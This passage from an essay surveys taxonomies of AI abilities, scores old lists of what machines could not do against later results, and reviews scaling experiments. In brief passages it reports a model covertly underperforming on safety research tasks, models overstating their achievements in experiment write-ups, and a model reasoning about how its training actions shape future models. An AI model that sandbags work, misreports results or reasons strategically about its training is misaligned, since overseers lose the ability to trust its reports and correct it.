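The ratings were soon out of date. Level 3 for problem solving includes mathematical word problems like those in standardised exams, and by October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, including word problems. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but as of June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no revised ratings. The page had added *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares the indicators with what occupations require. The published levels are best read as a record of what a group of experts thought in late 2024.

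### Ten abilities adapted from CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues stayed closest to CHC theory. Three of their ten abilities concern memory: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, and visual and auditory processing. Hernández-Orallo also lists ten broad abilities, but with one for long-term memory and two for speed.

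The regrouping barely changes the total. If long-term memory were one ability and speed were two, each with the same mark as before, GPT-5's score would be 58% instead of 57%. But it makes a big difference to a list of gaps. Storage scored 0 out of 10 and retrieval scored 4, so a combined entry would have scored 2, and a forecaster would have marked long-term memory as partly present without seeing that storage was missing.

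Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a fixed standard, the well-educated adult, so they can include abilities that nearly every adult has. One of their questions is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. They also added theory of mind to on-the-spot reasoning, although none of the ten broad abilities in Hernández-Orallo's version of CHC theory is about understanding other people. Such additions fill part of the gap in the theory, but somebody has to think of them, because correlations among people's scores won't reveal what is missing.

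Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They weren't entirely consistent, since their list includes how natural an AI's synthesised voice sounds and how quickly it can move a mouse pointer. They also say that their measurement does not directly predict automation, so using the score to forecast effects on jobs requires a further argument.

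### Ten faculties from research on the mind and brain

Burnell and colleagues drew on experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Patient studies can reveal capacities that correlations among healthy people don't show, because an injury may remove one capacity and leave another. For instance, people with amnesia can learn and keep a new skill even when they can't remember new facts, which is a reason to list skill learning separately. This reasoning is close to Hernández-Orallo's rule but uses real cases.

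Eight of the ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech and movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (including planning, suppressing habits and switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The narrower entries include object permanence, the knowledge that hidden objects still exist, which would be missing from a list based on CHC theory.

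Burnell and colleagues also account for features of AI that people lack. They treat text as a separate sense, because a language model takes in text directly while people have to see, hear or feel it. They divide language, which is one of the OECD's nine indicators, among perception, generation and learning instead of giving it its own faculty.

They left speed out of the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still recommend measuring it on every kind of task, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

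They leave out creativity because it is hard to measure objectively. Researchers commonly define a creative product as one that is new and good, but people disagree about what is good, and the standard varies by field. Burnell and colleagues suggest testing abilities that contribute to creativity instead, such as cognitive flexibility, world knowledge and problem solving. These are easier to test, but a system could do well on all of them and still produce dull work, and the forecaster's list would then show no gap.

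The faculties overlap. Intuitive physics, for example, appears under memory as knowledge and again under problem solving as a kind of reasoning. Problem solving also relies heavily on planning, which is one of the executive functions. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the faculties build on one another. The overlap does little harm when describing an AI system's strengths and weaknesses, but a forecaster could count one weakness in planning twice.

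### What the lists include and omit

| Capacity | Hernández-Orallo | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | No separate entry | Separate scale | No separate entry; fluency of ideas counts under memory retrieval | Divided among other faculties |
| Speed | Omitted | No separate scale | Separate ability | Measured separately from the faculties |
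| Metacognition | Separate ability | Separate scale, with critical thinking | No separate entry; avoiding invented facts counts under memory retrieval | Separate faculty |
| Attention | Separate ability, with search | No separate scale | Part of reasoning and working memory | Separate faculty |
| Social cognition | Separate ability, plus entries for emotion and communication | Separate scale | Theory of mind, under reasoning | Separate faculty |
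| Movement | Sensorimotor interaction and navigation | Manipulation and robotic intelligence | Omitted, apart from moving a pointer | Motor control, under generation |
| Consciousness | Omitted | Draft indicator, not in the release | Omitted | Omitted |

These choices affect which gaps a forecaster will find. Suppose an AI system could do everything except judge when a task was beyond its abilities. That gap would be obvious on three of the lists, but on the list from Hendrycks and colleagues it would show up only indirectly, as invented facts.

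The OECD came closest to including consciousness. Its *AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (2025) contains a draft indicator for consciousness, which the OECD did not release with the other nine. Burnell and colleagues list the generation of internal thoughts and describe conscious thought as critical to human problem solving. But they assess only what a system can accomplish, so consciousness could count on their list only through its effects on performance.

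### How much the agreement is worth

All four lists include memory, learning, vision, language and some form of reasoning. Three have separate entries for metacognition and social cognition. If four groups had arrived at these entries independently, that would be good evidence that the entries belong on the list.

Agreement among the groups is stronger evidence that a capacity matters for AI if they worked independently. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of including a capacity that doesn't matter. If four groups chose independently, the chance that all of them include it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four took it from the same body of psychology, the chance remains close to 30%.

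The groups were not independent. CHC theory is the basis of one list and a source for another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Kevin McGrew's work on CHC theory, and he is one of their co-authors. The OECD names Hernández-Orallo among the developers of its indicators, and he co-wrote the metacognition scale. Lucy Cheke and Joel Leibo reviewed the indicators or advised on them. Burnell and colleagues thank Cheke, Leibo and Hernández-Orallo for feedback on their taxonomy. Burnell and colleagues also cite the list from Hendrycks and colleagues, although they consider existing efforts too narrow.

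None of this shows that anyone copied, and advisers sometimes make a list less like its predecessors. The groups evidently made their own decisions about speed, creativity and movement. Hernández-Orallo also drew on animal research, which gives his list some support from outside human psychology. But any psychologist would expect a list of mental abilities to include memory, learning, vision, language and reasoning, so the lists' agreement on these adds little to what a textbook's contents page already shows.

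The agreement about what AI lacked is stronger evidence. The OECD's experts wrote that the systems of late 2024 could not learn in real time. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues noted that many current systems learned only during training or from the material in front of them. All three groups were looking at similar language models, so their observations are not fully independent either. But they concern how the models work, and are unlikely to result from a shared way of dividing up the human mind.

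## Old lists of what machines could not do, checked against later results

The OECD's ratings of late 2024 were out of date within about a year. Older lists give a better idea of how often AI later gained a capacity it had seemed to lack, and why. Six of them, published between 1950 and 2022, contain 47 things that somebody said machines could not do.

### The scoring rule

Each item gets one of five verdicts, based on evidence up to early December 2026:

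- closed mainly by scale, without a new method
- closed with an added method, such as reinforcement learning or training on robot movements
- disputed: good evidence points both ways, or the answer depends on which of two reasonable meanings the scorer chooses
- still missing: no system has shown the ability at the level of an ordinary adult, or of a competent professional if the work is professional
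- never testable: believers and doubters could not agree on any observation that would settle the matter

Items are judged by what a system does, regardless of how it does it. If a list includes an explanation of an item or a test for it, the verdict is based on that. One convincing demonstration settles an item permanently, so some of the evidence below is several years old. When it is unclear whether scale or an added method mattered more, the result is credited to the added method, which may understate the importance of scale. Another scorer using the same rules would disagree with some of the verdicts.

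### Turing's sixteen disabilities

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed 16 things that people insisted machines would never do, even while granting that machines could do many others. He replied that people usually gave no support for such claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and could each do only one narrow job.

| Verdict | Disabilities |
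|---|---|
| Closed mainly by scale | Use words properly |
| Closed with an added method | Be resourceful, make mistakes, make someone fall in love with it, learn from experience, be the subject of its own thought, do something really new |
| Disputed | Be kind, be friendly, have initiative, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong |
| Still missing | Have as much diversity of behaviour as a man |
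| Never testable | Be beautiful, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream |

Language models came to use words properly mainly as developers trained larger models on more text. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

Turing explained that a machine would be the subject of its own thought if, for instance, it helped to write its own programs or predicted the effect of changes to its own structure. The safety lab Apollo Research describes something close to this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). The model occasionally reasoned, without being asked, about how its actions in training would affect later models.

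Turing pointed out that a machine that draws conclusions by induction is bound to be wrong sometimes, so making mistakes was never much of a gap. AlphaZero learned from experience by playing board games against itself. AI agents are now resourceful enough to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take volunteers years, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026). AI has also made someone fall in love with it, as Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025). Anthropic's Claude did something really new when it found an answer to a decades-old mathematical question, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

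The disputed items mostly combine behaviour that AI shows with a motive or feeling that it may not have. Chatbots act friendly, but Turing meant the friendliness people have with each other. Agents choose their own steps, but people usually set the goal. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is hard to interpret as evidence on telling right from wrong. It reports that the GPT-6 Astra model quietly did worse work on some safety research, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of those tasks. The model may therefore have spotted real ethical questions but responded dishonestly.

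Turing thought that complaints about a machine's lack of diverse behaviour were complaints about its storage. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters, which take up 2.8 × 10¹² binary digits at 16 each, or 2,800 times Turing's figure. Extra storage has greatly widened the range of subjects one system can write about, but no single system can also cook, drive and look after a child.

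### Tasks from a textbook exercise

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* asks students to find out which tasks computers can currently do. *Exercise 1.18* in AIMA-exercises lists 11 tasks, from playing a decent game of table tennis to performing a complex surgical operation. Russell and Norvig gave answers for ten of them in the 2003 *Instructor's Manual*, then answered again in the 2010 manual and added driving in Victorville, California.

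They answered "no" both times to driving in central Cairo, buying a week's groceries at a market, and writing an intentionally funny story. Two of their "yes" answers had important limits. Computers could give legal advice in some areas but not in complex ones such as contract law, and robots assisted in surgery but could not plan and carry out a complex operation from start to finish. The tally includes these five items.

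The answer for driving in Cairo stayed "no", so a forecaster who looked only at the yes-or-no answers would have missed a lot of progress. In 2003 Russell and Norvig knew of no automated car that could avoid other cars or change lanes as needed. By 2010 some could change lanes and make turns on clearly marked roads in light to moderate traffic. Russell and Norvig also describe a 2004 race through the Mojave Desert in which the best robotic car covered 12 of the 240 kilometres. The next year, five cars finished a somewhat easier 212-kilometre course.

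Russell and Norvig thought machine legal advice on contract law would have to wait until someone encoded the "vast web of common-sense knowledge" behind business dealings. Nobody did, yet OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which covers contract law, as 298 out of 400, a pass in every American state that uses the exam. OpenAI also found that the model's exam results came mainly from pretraining. This makes contract law a dissolved item, a listed gap that closed without anyone building a dedicated component for it. The verdict is "closed mainly by scale", although passing an exam is easier than advising a client whose contract is unusual.

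Russell and Norvig complained that computers were funny only by accident or when they repeated memorised text. For *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) asked people to rate jokes by ChatGPT and by members of the public, and ChatGPT did better than most of the humans. Jokes are shorter than stories, but ChatGPT was funny on request rather than by accident. Its developers had trained it on human feedback as well as text, so the item counts as closed with an added method.

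The three physical tasks are still missing. For market shopping, Russell and Norvig wrote in both 2003 and 2010 that the component skills were nearly ready and that someone would have to integrate them. Sixteen years after the later edition, robots can do related work in places more orderly than a market, with its crowds and soft vegetables. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If a robot had the same independent chance of success with each of 30 groceries, it would collect them all without a failure about 29% of the time (0.96³⁰).

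General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

In *SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025), a robot carried out one long stage of gallbladder removal by itself on eight organs taken from pigs, and it succeeded every time. That is well short of a whole operation on a living patient. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, which is a harder test than Victorville, but nobody has demonstrated one that can cope with central Cairo.

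### Ingredients of human thought

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017) argued that the neural networks of the time lacked five main ingredients of human learning: intuitive physics, intuitive psychology (understanding what others want and believe), compositionality (building new ideas out of familiar parts), causal models of the world, and learning to learn (using past learning to pick up new tasks quickly). In one of their examples, a network had played the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours, while the people it was compared with had practised for about two.

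The gap in learning to learn has closed mainly through scale. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, and that larger models were better at this. Nobody had built a component for this ability. The training still took far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a scorer who cares about total experience would call this item disputed.

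The other four ingredients are disputed. Models answer everyday questions about physics well, but they did poorly on the IntPhys 2 videos in 2025, and the robotics results of late 2026 are mixed. AI's success at persuasion suggests some grasp of psychology, although an argument can persuade without insight into the particular listener.

For causal models, one test is whether AI can work out by experiment what makes something better. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to improve a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human invention, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the invention. The models can run experiments and learn something from them, but they learned less than the best human researchers did.

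The philosopher Paul Thagard made a checklist of twenty characteristics of human intelligence. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Bots and Beasts*, he used it to evaluate machines such as AlphaZero and self-driving cars, and animals such as octopuses and bees. *Bots and Beasts* (Thagard, 2021) singled out consciousness, emotion and creativity as human capacities that AI still fell short of, and learning how to learn as an advantage people had over machines. The tally uses those four. Thagard (2026) has since drafted a book that uses the features and mechanisms of intelligence to evaluate newer AI, including models that reason step by step.

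Consciousness and felt emotion are never testable under the scoring rule, and learning to learn gets the same verdict as before. Creativity is disputed. One new theorem is enough to show that a machine can do something really new, which was the item Turing recorded. But Thagard was comparing AI with human creativity as a whole, and in the Epoch AI experiment, people were still well ahead at one kind of invention.

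### Abilities that two psychologists denied to AI

Michael Eysenck, co-author of the textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, and Christine Eysenck, a retired psychology teacher, compared people and machines in *AI vs Humans* (2022). They quoted eight capabilities that Booch and colleagues had found lacking in AI in 2020, and added five of their own: basic consciousness, meta-consciousness (knowing that one is having a conscious experience), understanding, selective attention and general intelligence.

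| Verdict | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Closed mainly by scale | Common-sense reasoning |
| Closed with an added method | Abstraction, combining learning with reasoning, selective attention |
| Disputed | Generalisation, causal analysis, ethical reasoning, meta-consciousness, general intelligence |
| Still missing | Robustness, explainability |
| Never testable | Basic consciousness, understanding |

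The claim about selective attention was wrong from the start for the best-known language models. Eysenck and Eysenck supported it by quoting a statement that an AI system gives every word of a sentence equal weight. But they discuss BERT and GPT-3 at length, and both are transformers, which work by giving some words more weight than others. Reasoning models have since combined learning with reasoning, because reinforcement learning improves their reasoning. The new mathematical proofs also need plenty of abstraction.

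Eysenck and Eysenck wrote that even human-like performance across many language tasks would not show that AI understood language as people do. They relied on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. If that argument is right, no test score could justify removing understanding from the list of what AI lacks.

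Eysenck and Eysenck's case on consciousness depends on theories. One is integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by φ, roughly the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Some of the theory's supporters argue that φ is zero in networks that pass signals in only one direction. Eysenck and Eysenck accept that φ is hard to assess in AI models. They also describe evidence against the theory, and a reader who rejects it has no reason to accept a conclusion about consciousness that rests on it.

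They tied meta-consciousness to skills that are easier to test, such as monitoring whether a strategy is working and changing it if it isn't, and said AI had none of them. Reasoning models often change strategy partway through a problem. They are worse at judging the result. In the Epoch AI experiment, the models' write-ups overstated what the models had achieved. The item is disputed because this evidence doesn't settle whether any experience accompanies the monitoring.

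Whether AI has general intelligence is disputed, partly because definitions differ. Eysenck and Eysenck cited a 2019 estimate that put the best AI system's IQ at 47, against 55 for a six-year-old. Such an estimate would make little sense for GPT-6.2 Astra because its abilities are so uneven. It can help produce new algorithms but failed in 39 of 100 attempts to control a simulated humanoid. The same test is a reason to call generalisation disputed, because the model did fairly well, but not reliably, at a task very unlike writing text.

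AI systems still lack robustness and explainability. Futurism reported in November 2026 that hackers had hijacked an AI tool in the course of stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that October. OpenAI investigated GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research but could not find the exact cause.

### Rob Toews's four failings

In 2021 a popular magazine published Rob Toews's list of things AI could not do. Three years later, Bob Carpenter found the list near the top of a web search and checked it against GPT-4. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (Carpenter, 2024) quotes four abilities from the list: using common sense, learning continuously, understanding cause and effect, and reasoning ethically.

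Carpenter thought GPT-4 was "pretty bad" at causal inference but probably good enough to answer Toews's complaint about cause and effect, since people are bad at it too. He cited baseball commentators who draw conclusions about a player's nerves from ten turns at bat. If GPT-4 gained this ability in the same way as its exam skills, scale was the main reason the item was resolved. This verdict is more favorable to AI than the one on Lake and colleagues' item, which called for machines to build causal models of the world.

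Carpenter considered ethical reasoning a matter of opinion, because the answer depended on whether one shared the values that the developers had trained into the model. Determined users could also still get it to produce hateful text. OpenAI's later findings on GPT-6 Astra leave the item disputed.

AI still lacks continuous learning. Carpenter found that GPT-4 adapted within a conversation but retained nothing long term without further training. Burnell and colleagues described many systems similarly in March 2026, although some now compensate by keeping notes in files. Turing's item about learning from experience would also count as missing if it had meant this kind of learning.

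### How common sense came off the list

Toews's example of common sense was a man who goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. When asked what he ate, people will say steak. AI struggled with such questions in 2021, but by 2024 GPT-4 got them mostly right. Carpenter added that steak is only the most likely answer, because the man might have sent it back and had the fish.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a more careful test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example by Terry Winograd, another computer scientist. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, but the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In an example from Eysenck and Eysenck, John takes a water bottle out of his backpack so that "it" will be lighter, or so that "it" will be handy. "It" is the backpack in the first sentence and the bottle in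 the second. Grammar doesn't help, and a program that always picks the same noun will get one sentence of each pair wrong. A solver seems to need some knowledge of bottles and backpacks to do better than chance.

For several years after the Winograd Schema Challenge appeared, every system scored below 65%, while people scored above 90%. In *AI vs Humans*, Eysenck and Eysenck reported a later score of 72.5% for a version of BERT and described it as still well below human performance. But several systems had passed 90% by 2019, more than two years before *AI vs Humans* came out, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Those systems were large language models that researchers had trained further on problems of the same kind.

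That extra training was an added method, but it proved mostly unnecessary. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored about 88% in 2020 with no special training on the schemas. Some of the schemas were in its training text, but leaving those out of the test lowered the score only slightly. This is why common sense counts as closed mainly by scale on both lists.

Passing the test did not show that the models had human common sense. Levesque had hoped that nobody could do well without it, but Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the schemas were a weaker test than they had seemed. Other experiments from the same period showed that models used shortcuts. Eysenck and Eysenck describe one in which BERT was tested on whether one sentence implied another. It tended to answer yes whenever the two contained the same words, so it classified "the judge paid the actor" as implying "the actor paid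 the judge". On sentences designed to expose this shortcut, BERT scored close to 0% and people about 80%.

A forecaster who listed "common sense" in 2011, with the Winograd challenge as the test, would have had to cross it off by 2020. The machines that had passed the test by then were not reliable assistants, though the forecaster might have expected that of machines with common sense.

### A three-year bet on compositionality

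In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a red sphere, a blue cube and a yellow pyramid, but it often failed to put them where the user asked. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, compared it to a system that treats a request as an unordered bag of words. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

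They bet $100, and Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, the model got at least one image right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

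| Date | System | Prompts right, out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Graders disagreed about whether the images matched the prompts. In September 2022, Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed that Google's Imagen had got three prompts right, enough to win the bet. Surge AI's professional graders accepted only one. They thought the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the red basketball was rather orange. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported that neither model passed. For Imagen 3, Alexander counted three successes and *Checking in on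 Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four. Depending on the grader, this gap closed after three months or after two and a half years or more.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic, putting the chance of a win during 2023 at 90% when none came that year. Alexander was right that the prompts would become easy, and Vitor overestimated their difficulty, but Alexander's guess of a few months was much too short.

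The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus tried new prompts on GPT-4o. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. The model also misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the errors.

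Memorising the five prompts can't fully explain GPT-4o's success, because Marcus found that it could also handle a similar new prompt about a scientist in a nightclub with a frisbee and a basketball. Alexander found a prompt that it failed, about a fox, a newspaper, a raven and a key. He suggested that the model was like a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and that it might do better if it could plan, draw one part at a time and check its work. On this view, a model can combine only a limited number of parts, but that limit will keep rising. Marcus thinks the limitations are inherent in language models, and he predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

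Compositionality therefore remains disputed. Even if the bet settled it, the improvement could not be attributed to scale alone, because the design also changed. OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the language model, whereas DALL-E 3 was a separate system that received written instructions.

### The tally

| List | Items | Closed mainly by scale | Closed with an added method | Disputed | Still missing | Never testable |
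|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Russell and Norvig, 2003 and 2010 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Lake and colleagues, 2017 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Thagard, 2021 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Toews, 2021 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eysenck and Eysenck, 2022 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 47 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 7 |

By these verdicts, 17 of the 47 items have closed, 7 of them mainly through scale. The share that has closed depends heavily on how the disputed and untestable items are counted.

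| Way of counting | Closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed items count as open | 17 of 47 | 36% |
| The same, leaving out untestable items | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| Disputed items count as closed | 33 of 47 | 70% |
| The same, leaving out untestable items | 33 of 40 | 83% |

An optimist and a sceptic could therefore agree on every verdict and still report 83% and 36%.

The seven items machines still lack are less varied than the lists they come from. Four involve acting in the physical world: driving in Cairo, shopping at the market, performing a surgical operation and showing the full range of human behaviour. Machines have not yet achieved any item of that kind on any of the lists. The other three are robustness, explainability and continuous learning.

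### Why this is not a general rate

Neither the 36% nor any other share in the table can be used to predict how many gaps on a new list will close, because people remember lists that turned out to be wrong. Suppose that 30% of all listed items have closed, and that a closed item is three times as likely to be remembered as an open one. Then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the remembered items would have closed. Turing's list is an extreme case, since he collected the claims to argue against them. Carpenter used a better method, choosing Toews's list from a web search, but four items are too few to give a rate.

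The lists also overlap. Three include ethics and three include causation, while common sense, humour, creativity, consciousness and learning to learn each appear on two. If we count each repeated subject once, and treat it as disputed where the verdicts differ, 38 items remain, of which 12 (32%) have closed. Only four of those 12 closed mainly through scale.

Vague wording gives the scorer a lot of freedom. None of the five tasks from Russell and Norvig ended up disputed, because it is fairly clear what would count as completing a task such as buying groceries at a market. Of the other 42 items, 16 (38%) ended up disputed. A forecaster who wants a checkable list should write down tasks or tests alongside the names of capacities, although the Winograd schemas show that a clear test can still measure the wrong thing.

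The gaps on Turing's list had 76 years to close and those on Eysenck and Eysenck's had four, so the combined share of closed gaps does not correspond to any single period. Forecasting requires the number of gaps that close per year, but most of these gaps have no agreed closing date. Even for the image bet, where the two sides wrote down the prompts and the pass mark in advance, the possible dates are almost three years apart.

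## Experiments on which abilities improve as models grow

The tally lists seven of the old gaps as closed by scale, but those verdicts relied on what developers happened to change between one model and the next. A scaling experiment gives better evidence. Researchers train models of different sizes with the same design, training method and kind of data, then give them all the same test. If scores rise with size, scale improves the ability, but if they stay flat, scale alone isn't enough, at least over the range of sizes tested.

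Researchers usually plot the scores against the computation that went into training. For a transformer, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Making both ten times larger multiplies the computation by 100.

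Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, is the measure that responds most steadily to scale. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is much less informative about particular abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. Researchers have had to test abilities separately to find out.

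### Sudden gains and temporary losses

The largest early attempt was BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks from several hundred researchers, such as finding checkmate in one move and guessing a film from emoji. In *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), Srivastava and colleagues gave the tasks to families of OpenAI and Google models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters. Performance tended to improve gradually with size on tasks that mostly needed knowledge, but on tasks with several steps it often stayed near chance and then improved abruptly. Size made no difference on some tasks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues suggested in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) that these tasks might depend on different underlying abilities.

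Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lacked it, large ones had it, and extending the small models' performance curve would not have predicted it. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could do almost no three-digit addition, and scores began to climb at 13 billion parameters. If many abilities behave this way, a flat line in a scaling experiment is little help in predicting whether a larger model will gain the missing ability.

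*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability as models grow are often produced by the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb. The paper found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

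This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five. Forecasting works best with both kinds of score, since partial credit shows that a capacity is developing and the strict score shows when it becomes useful.

Some abilities got worse as models grew. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find such cases and described 11 of them in *Inverse Scaling*. In one task, models had to write a quotation ending in the word "heavy", given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models had learned the proverb better, so they were more likely to write "fonder". Wei and other Google researchers then tried the 11 tasks on a model with 540 billion parameters. Performance had fallen with size and then recovered on six tasks, and it kept falling on only four.

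These results are now out of date. By 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the hardest BIG-Bench tasks, and Google researchers had released a harder replacement. But those models had also learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether scale alone would have been enough to reach those scores.

### Abilities that infants have

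BIG-bench collected whatever tasks researchers proposed, while *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) started from developmental psychology. The study tested models that take in both images and text on core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, space and other people that humans have from early childhood. It covered 12 abilities, arranged by the stages of Jean Piaget's theory of child development.

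| Stage | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (infancy) | Object boundaries, continuity, object permanence, spatial understanding, perceptual constancy |
| Concrete operational (middle childhood) | Intuitive physics, perspective-taking (what others see), conservation (pouring water into a taller glass doesn't add any), hierarchy (which categories include which) |
| Formal operational (adolescence) | Intentionality (what others want), mechanical reasoning, tool use |

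Li and colleagues' benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 multiple-choice questions, with more than 95 for each ability. To test object permanence, for example, annotators filmed a ball going under one of several cups, then shuffled the cups, and the model had to locate the ball. Each question appeared with its options in every rotated order, so a model couldn't gain by favouring option A. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 styles of prompt, which gave 2,530 results. The open models had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters.

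The models did best on the abilities that children develop last, where they matched or passed people. They struggled with the abilities that infants have, while people did well throughout. The later abilities also improved more as models grew, while the early ones improved less or not at all. A forecaster who ranked the 12 abilities by how easy they are for people would expect the reverse.

Li and colleagues also tested whether advanced abilities build on basic ones, as developmental theory predicts. They found no correlation between a model's scores on advanced abilities and its scores on the basic abilities thought to support them. A forecaster who assumed that AI must master object permanence before mechanical reasoning would therefore have predicted too late a date for mechanical reasoning.

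A last experiment examined how the models reached their correct answers. The researchers altered only the feature of an image that determined the correct answer. A model that understands the scene should change its answer, while one that relies on what such pictures usually show will repeat the old one. By this measure, larger models were no closer to understanding and relied on shortcuts. Some of the improvement on the advanced abilities may therefore come from shortcuts rather than understanding.

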